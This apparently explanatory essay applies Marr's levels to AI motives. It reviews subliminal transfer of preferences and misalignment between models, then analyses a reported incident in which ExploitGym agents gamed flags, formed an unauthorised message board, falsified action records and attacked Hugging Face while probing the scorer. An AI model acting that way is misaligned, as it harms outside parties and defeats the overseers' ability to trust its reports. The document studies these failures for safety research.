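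Optimizers are easier to place among Marr's levels because they are procedures for changing weights, which puts them at the algorithmic level of the learning process. In the experiments by Blank and colleagues, SGD and Adam solved the same problem about equally well but produced students with different preferences. This counts against the same-algorithm premise but not against hardware independence. The dopamine evidence does not help the premise here, because it concerns which error the brain computes, and SGD and Adam can both work from the same error.

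LoRA also belongs among the steps of learning, because it limits which changes those steps can make. Yet engineers usually choose it to avoid the cost of training all the weights. Marr observed that the available hardware affects which algorithm suits a system. Here, a choice made for hardware reasons could decide whether a student named the cat 3% or 87% of the time.

A preference for owls is a limited kind of motivation. Students mention their favoured animal both when asked about it and in everyday answers such as short stories. The steering vector also fits one of the meanings of motivation given earlier, an internal representation that changes behaviour when researchers alter it. But these results don't show a student pursuing owls despite obstacles.

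### Would ordinary data drown out the effect?

A defender of the reply can object that training a model on number sequences is unusual. Most training data have meaningful content, and a strong lesson in that content might outweigh any slight influence from the teacher's preferences.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues varied the short opening instruction that language models often receive, which tells them who they are. The original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. One student was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with Qwen's usual opening instruction. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when that instruction was present and 12.9% when it was absent. Another student, trained with an instruction saying it was ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that instruction and 0.9% under Qwen's usual one.

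Transmission can also be much weaker when the task is less artificial. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher model to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, then trained student models only to match its answers about handwritten digits. Small, simple student networks made the same mistake about 41% as often as their teacher. Convolutional networks, a design commonly used for images, hardly ever did.

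But meaningful data do not always prevent the effect, since correct maths reasoning made a student misaligned. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues steered teachers toward unwanted behaviour and trained students only on harmless data those teachers produced. Their measure of how much of the behaviour transferred to the students reached 0.61 in Qwen2.5 and 0.32 in Llama 2.

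Feng and colleagues describe two further methods that use ordinary text. In phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests, and a filter removes every answer that seems to refer to the preference. In logit-linear selection, researchers use existing pairs of better and worse answers instead of having the teacher write anything. They keep the pairs for which instructing the teacher to hold the preference would most increase how strongly it favors the better answer. Students acquired the preference by both methods. More data from the biased source strengthened the effect, so a large dataset does not in itself protect against it. These results leave open what would happen if a biased teacher had written only a small part of a large and varied dataset.

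Phantom transfer gives the defender some support because it can work between different base models. Later researchers, including Arthur Conmy, attributed this to subtle traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models can often find by reading it. If they are right, a preference carried by the meaning of the data can reach systems with quite different weights, while one that depends on a network's incidental details mostly spreads only to closely related networks. A person and a network that read the same stories about friendship might both learn from what the stories mean.

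Studying people would still not have warned anyone that a model could pick up a preference for owls from number sequences. Nobody would expect a child to become fond of owls by copying out an owl-lover's lists of numbers, and no two people start life with the same connections between their brain cells. But companies often make many copies of one model and train some of them on what others have written.

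## Explaining why AI agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them under contract.

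This claim is about why a large group of AI systems did something harmful, and people may base safety decisions on it. How much we can conclude from it depends on which of Marr's levels it describes and on what the investigators could see.

### Which problem were the agents solving?

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and prove that it got in by submitting a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the practice programs can't be broken into through that weakness, which makes those tasks unintentionally impossible.

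Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some of them set up a message board without permission. About 1,200 agents used it, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without doing it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so the flag alone would have earned a perfect score.

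There are therefore at least three answers to the question of what problem the agents were solving:

- The assigned problem was to break into the practice program through the specified weakness.
- The scored problem was to submit the right flag.
- The problem as the agents understood it was to submit the right flag and make it look honestly earned.

Only the last of these explains why the agents wanted to know more about the scorer. Someone who knew the real scoring rule and assumed that the agents would do whatever scored best would have expected them to submit the flag and stop. So a correct description at the computational level has to include the agents' beliefs, which are not in the assignment or the scoring rule. This makes the same-problem premise harder to check, because two systems with the same reward function may face different problems if they have different beliefs about how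 they will be judged.

### How the investigators identified a motive

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. Each transcript recorded an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The investigators also talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

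Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the others were copies of an unreleased research model.

The agents' circumstances are part of the case for the scorer motive. They already had the flags, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so stolen solutions would have been of little use to them. But they thought they lacked information about the scorer.

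The rest comes from what the agents wrote. Sol read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged every reason it found for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or other agents' records of the tasks | 89 |
| Gaining resources that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
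| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the two most common tags (97 + 89 − 100), so Sol also chose a primary motive for each agent. It chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues point out that these motives are hard to tell apart, since an agent could want another agent's record for reasons other than copying a solution. They did not have time to check the classification closely.

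That reasonably supports a claim about what "seemed" to be the main motive, but the sample came from a single hour when the attack was already under way. The agents that started or led it may have had other reasons. One leading coordinator wrote about looking for earlier agents' records of its own task, and added that it "can help broader ecosystem". Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

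The 100 agents also provide weaker evidence than 100 independent cases would. Most were presumably copies of one model, they had read many of the same messages, and a single other model classified them all. If the research model tends to write about scoring regardless of what it is doing, or if Sol tends to pick out reasons of that kind, the same mistake would recur in many transcripts.

Public discussion has focused more on how the agents helped one another. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, found their attention to collective goals over individual ones among the most striking parts of the investigation. Some agents did run experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But these experiments mostly belonged to other projects on the message board, and Sol tagged only 21 of the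 100 attackers as wanting to help. One agent that others had persuaded to end its run early wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It thought the scorer would disqualify it anyway, so it believed it was giving up very little.

### What the investigators could not establish

Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It once left out a large amount of data, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading. In one case an agent had disguised something harmful as routine, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. Another copy of Sol, asked to review the case, suggested that the first summary might even have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents had approved it. A reader like this will probably also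 be too willing to accept an agent's stated reasons.

The investigators saw no specific instance of Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the models helping him would sabotage the work, but that he expects this to change in future investigations.

They also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the attack. This ruled out the most direct test of a motive, which is to put the same agent in the same situation with one thing changed.

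Their agreement with OpenAI kept them from investigating how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why the agents acted on each other's requests, but following it up was outside the agreement.

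According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators in a fuller inquiry would try to trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs and would ask whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

The agents' written reasoning was unusually frank. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, and in at least 96 transcripts they succeeded in doing so in small tests. Yet a search of all the transcripts found no sign that they had tried to disguise their reasoning to fool the scorer.

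The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at their chains of thought. The investigators are unsure why, but they mention that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. If what a model writes there has never affected its reward, the model has had less opportunity to learn to write something misleading. For a similar reason, a private diary is often better evidence of a person's motives than a statement to the police.

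However, frank reasoning may still be incomplete, because a model can be influenced by things it doesn't write down. This happened when language models learned to favour owls from lists of numbers. The agents also wrote in shorthand that the investigators could not always understand.

As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be after the scorer or something else. If agents that are after the scorer mention it 90% of the time and other agents do so 30% of the time, one mention raises the probability of the scorer motive from 50% to 75%. If the rates are 60% and 40%, the probability rises only to 60%.

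Newer models may be closer to the second case. On 3 September 2026, eight days after the investigators published their findings, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls its most capable broadly deployed model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that the company's own tests found a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". eWeek's article *GPT-6 Astra* names GPT-5.6 in the comparison. Monitorability here means how well someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

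If Astra agents did something similar, investigators with the same kind of transcripts would have weaker grounds for saying why, because monitorability decreased. Astra might write down less of what affects its decisions. The decrease does not show that its reasoning is false or that it hides its motives.

### Five claims about the agents

Accepting the scorer motive is not enough to explain the attack or to know how to prevent another one. Both require further claims, which matter for safety and need different evidence, but are easy to confuse with the scorer motive.

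| Claim | Level it needs | Evidence available | Does evidence about people help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents behave acceptably on tested inputs | Computational, and only which outputs follow which inputs | Test results | Very little, though people have to decide what is acceptable |
| They will behave acceptably on untested inputs | Algorithmic, for the trained system, unless the new inputs closely resemble the tested ones | Varied tests, and in this case a serious failure | It suggests what to vary, but tests made for people can mislead |
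| They attacked mainly to understand the scorer | Computational if a pattern of behaviour is enough; algorithmic if a motive has to be an internal state | Actions, messages and written reasoning, but no experiments | Yes, as a source of hypotheses and of ways to interpret a plan |
| A certain training method will produce this motive | Algorithmic for the learning process, including its data and starting weights, plus the rewards it uses | No published evidence about these agents; experiments on other models | Only where people and models share both a learning rule and the relevant rewards |
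| A certain edit will remove this motive | Algorithmic to find what carries the motive, and also implementational if weights belong there, as Ku and colleagues think | None for these agents; partial success with simpler traits in other models | Hardly at all |

The claim about tested inputs is the easiest to support, but even for ordinary inputs, a test can miss a low rate of attacks. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, there would still be a 5% chance that none of 1,000 tested agents attacked anyone. At that rate, about 60 of 20,000 agents would attack.

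Testing even a thousand agents one at a time would also have missed how they affect each other, because there might have been no attack for any of them to join. Of 533 agents already using the message board, more than 90% joined the attack.

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that giving a language model carefully chosen inputs is a form of behavioural science, and that it has revealed more about these models than looking inside them has. In one case they describe, researchers found that GPT-4 could decode a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet but had trouble writing in it. Someone who had tested only decoding would have expected it to do both.

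Holtzman and Tan also consider language models easier to study than people, because a researcher can repeat an experiment on the same model with one detail changed. The investigators lost this advantage when OpenAI shut down the research model. Holtzman and Tan add that being observed doesn't change how language models behave. The ExploitGym agents are a strong counterexample, since much of what they did depended on what they thought the scorer would see.

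Evidence about people can suggest good tests, but a test that works for people may not measure the same thing in a model. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a standard test of whether someone can track another person's false belief. A character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", so she should think it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then varied the story, for example by making the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn. In many of these variations, the model still answered as if she had been fooled. Other researchers found that spelling out what a character could see removed many of these errors. A person who passes the original test would rarely fail the variations, so we can infer more from a person's success than from the model's.

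To support the claim about training, researchers would have to train similar models with and without a suspected cause and compare them. Human experience might suggest which cause to test. For example, people sometimes cheat when a manager sets targets they can't meet, and the investigators think impossible tasks led the agents to look for ways to cheat. Researchers could test this by removing impossible tasks from training, and they wouldn't have to assume that people and models learn alike.

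The claim about editing faces an extra difficulty, because the agents seem to have wanted to understand the scorer as a means to something else. Suppose engineers found and removed the internal representation behind this interest. An agent that still wanted to pass, and still believed that the scorer would check its method, could work out again that it needed to know about the scorer. The edit would have to change whatever made the agent willing to cheat.

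He and colleagues describe representation engineering, which tries to find and edit a model's internal representations of concepts. They also observe that research on AI deception has focused more on which parts of a network carry it out than on what the deception is for. Without knowing its purpose, engineers can check whether one form of deception has stopped, but they have little idea where it might reappear.

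### Can behaviour settle a motive?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought patterns of behaviour could settle what a system wants. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), a book that *Digital Dogs in Hats* draws on to discuss language models, he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on what the thing is made of, and the design stance relies on what it is supposed to do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and works out what it would do, given the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. People who play against a chess program usually take the intentional stance, because they can't predict its moves from its circuits.

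For Dennett, a system whose behaviour is reliably predictable in this way really has those beliefs and desires, and no further fact about its internal workings is needed to make that true. On this view, the investigators were right about the agents if the interpretation that best predicts what the agents did includes the scorer motive.

The motive helps explain why agents that already had the flags kept looking for information. One agent that had organised much of the work on the message board seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after a search found nothing connecting the company to the practice programs. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

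*Three frameworks for AI mentality*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, uses Marr's levels to argue that mechanistic objections to AI mentality are often too quick. One such objection would be that the agents were just networks multiplying numbers, which leaves nothing for beliefs and desires to explain. But a cash register still adds, even if we can fully describe its gears. Likewise, a full account of a network's arithmetic would not by itself show whether the network has goals.

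A better objection to Dennett is that several interpretations may fit the same behaviour. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson raised this problem for interpreting people long before there were language models, and the theorem about planners and rewards discussed earlier is a formal version of it. The agents' behaviour suggests at least these possibilities:

- Each agent wanted to pass its own task, and helped others because they might help it.
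- Each agent wanted as many agents as possible to pass.
- Each agent treated requests on the message board as instructions and followed them.

Some evidence counts against the simplest version of each of these explanations. Agents that thought they had no chance of passing still helped, but others hesitated when helping would have meant giving up a lot. One agent read about the attack, judged it malicious and decided to stay out, which an agent that merely followed requests would not have done. The agents may also have had different motives from each other, or a single agent may have had a mixture of these motives.

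Dennett could accept that sometimes no fact decides between two interpretations. For safety this is uncomfortable, because interpretations that fit past behaviour equally well may predict different things in future. But that also means experiments can sometimes separate them. Researchers could rerun the tasks in a sealed copy of the environment and vary what the agents know:

- If the agents mainly want to understand the scorer, an exact description of how it works should remove most of their interest in looking further.
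- If they mainly want solutions, giving them solutions should have more effect.
- If they want to help each other, they should continue to share what they find after they have passed their own tasks.

In the experiment, researchers would have to describe to the agents a scorer that a copied flag can't satisfy. If the researchers said that the scorer checks only the flag, the agents could cheat at once and would have no reason to look further, whatever their earlier motive.

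### Looking for beliefs and desires inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers go beyond interpreting behaviour and try to build a "thought logging" system. It would take a description of an AI system's algorithm, perhaps along with facts about its environment, and produce a running list of what the AI believes and wants. The list could also include the AI's reasons and the internal mechanisms responsible for each belief or desire.

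An invented log for one of the ExploitGym agents might read:

- Goal: pass this task.
- Belief: the scorer will check how I obtained the flag.
- Belief: Hugging Face may hold information about the scorer.
- Goal: get that information.

This looks much like a chain of thought, but an agent writes its own chain of thought and may leave things out. A separate system would produce the thought log by examining the agent's internal states, so the log could include a goal that the agent never wrote about. It could also show whether the goal of understanding the scorer was active when the agent decided to join, or appeared only in an explanation the agent wrote afterwards.

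Nobody has built anything close to this for a large model. Chalmers says that even for people, we have such logs only in a "piecemeal and limited way", based mostly on behaviour and occasionally on known links between brain states and thoughts. A complete log is impossible in practice because a system could have infinitely many beliefs. According to The Decoder, he considers partial logs feasible, such as logs of the beliefs and goals active at a given moment.

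His proposal shows how little human evidence helps at this level. Researchers have no reliable way to read desires from a human brain, so someone defending the computational-level reply has no such method to try to adapt to a network. Researchers would have to develop a thought log for a network largely from research on networks.

Its developers would also have to use behaviour to check that the log is right. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how we usually approach people: we attribute plausible mental states to them, then try to change what they do by influencing those states. A thought log could be tested similarly. If it lists "get information about the scorer" as a goal, weakening the corresponding internal state should make the agent less interested in the scorer and leave its other abilities mostly intact. The researchers would have to say in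 advance what counts as the corresponding state, because causal abstraction is too easy to satisfy without such a limit.

Chalmers and Dennett therefore disagree more about what a motive is than about what researchers should do next. Evidence from inside a network would be most useful when behaviour fits several interpretations, as it does here.

### Outcomes and control

One could instead set motives aside and judge AI systems by what they achieve. Brian Cheung defends a view of this kind in *Beneficial Misalignment* (2026), published on the website of the MIT laboratory led by Tomaso Poggio, Marr's former collaborator. Cheung objects to measuring progress in AI by similarity to the human brain. By "alignment" he means this similarity, not whether a system's goals fit what people intend. His example is the 37th move in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol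 in 2016. There was about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play this move, which helped AlphaGo win. Cheung concludes that we should ask whether a system achieves the goals we care about, not whether it thinks as we do.

This is a good reason not to treat a human-like network as safe or an unfamiliar one as dangerous. The ExploitGym agents wrote about peers, fairness and sacrifice in very human terms, and they still attacked a company. But outcomes are an incomplete guide when a system can appear to succeed. An agent that completed its task honestly would have received the same score as one that copied the flag. Cheung also wants AI to learn from environments that "create the outcomes we want", and someone has to decide how to measure those outcomes. It would help to know whether a system is trying to achieve the outcome or to satisfy the measure.

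Eleni Angelou, a philosopher at the City University of New York, asks what kinds of explanation would let us understand a system well enough to control it. In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (2025), she finds Marr's levels useful for language models but calls them a "leaky abstraction", because one has to argue for where to draw the line between levels. She also proposes a pragmatist approach to studying these models.

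Her question is useful here because different ways of preventing another attack depend on different explanations. Engineers can isolate agents from outside computers and from one another without knowing what the agents want. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has said it is strengthening its security and monitoring, which doesn't depend on the scorer motive either. The case for removing impossible tasks depends on what set off the search for ways to cheat, and the investigators have good evidence about that.

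Telling agents exactly how the scorer works, in the hope that they will stop trying to find out, may achieve nothing if the investigators are wrong about the scorer motive. Even if they are right, it may leave the agents as willing to cheat as before.
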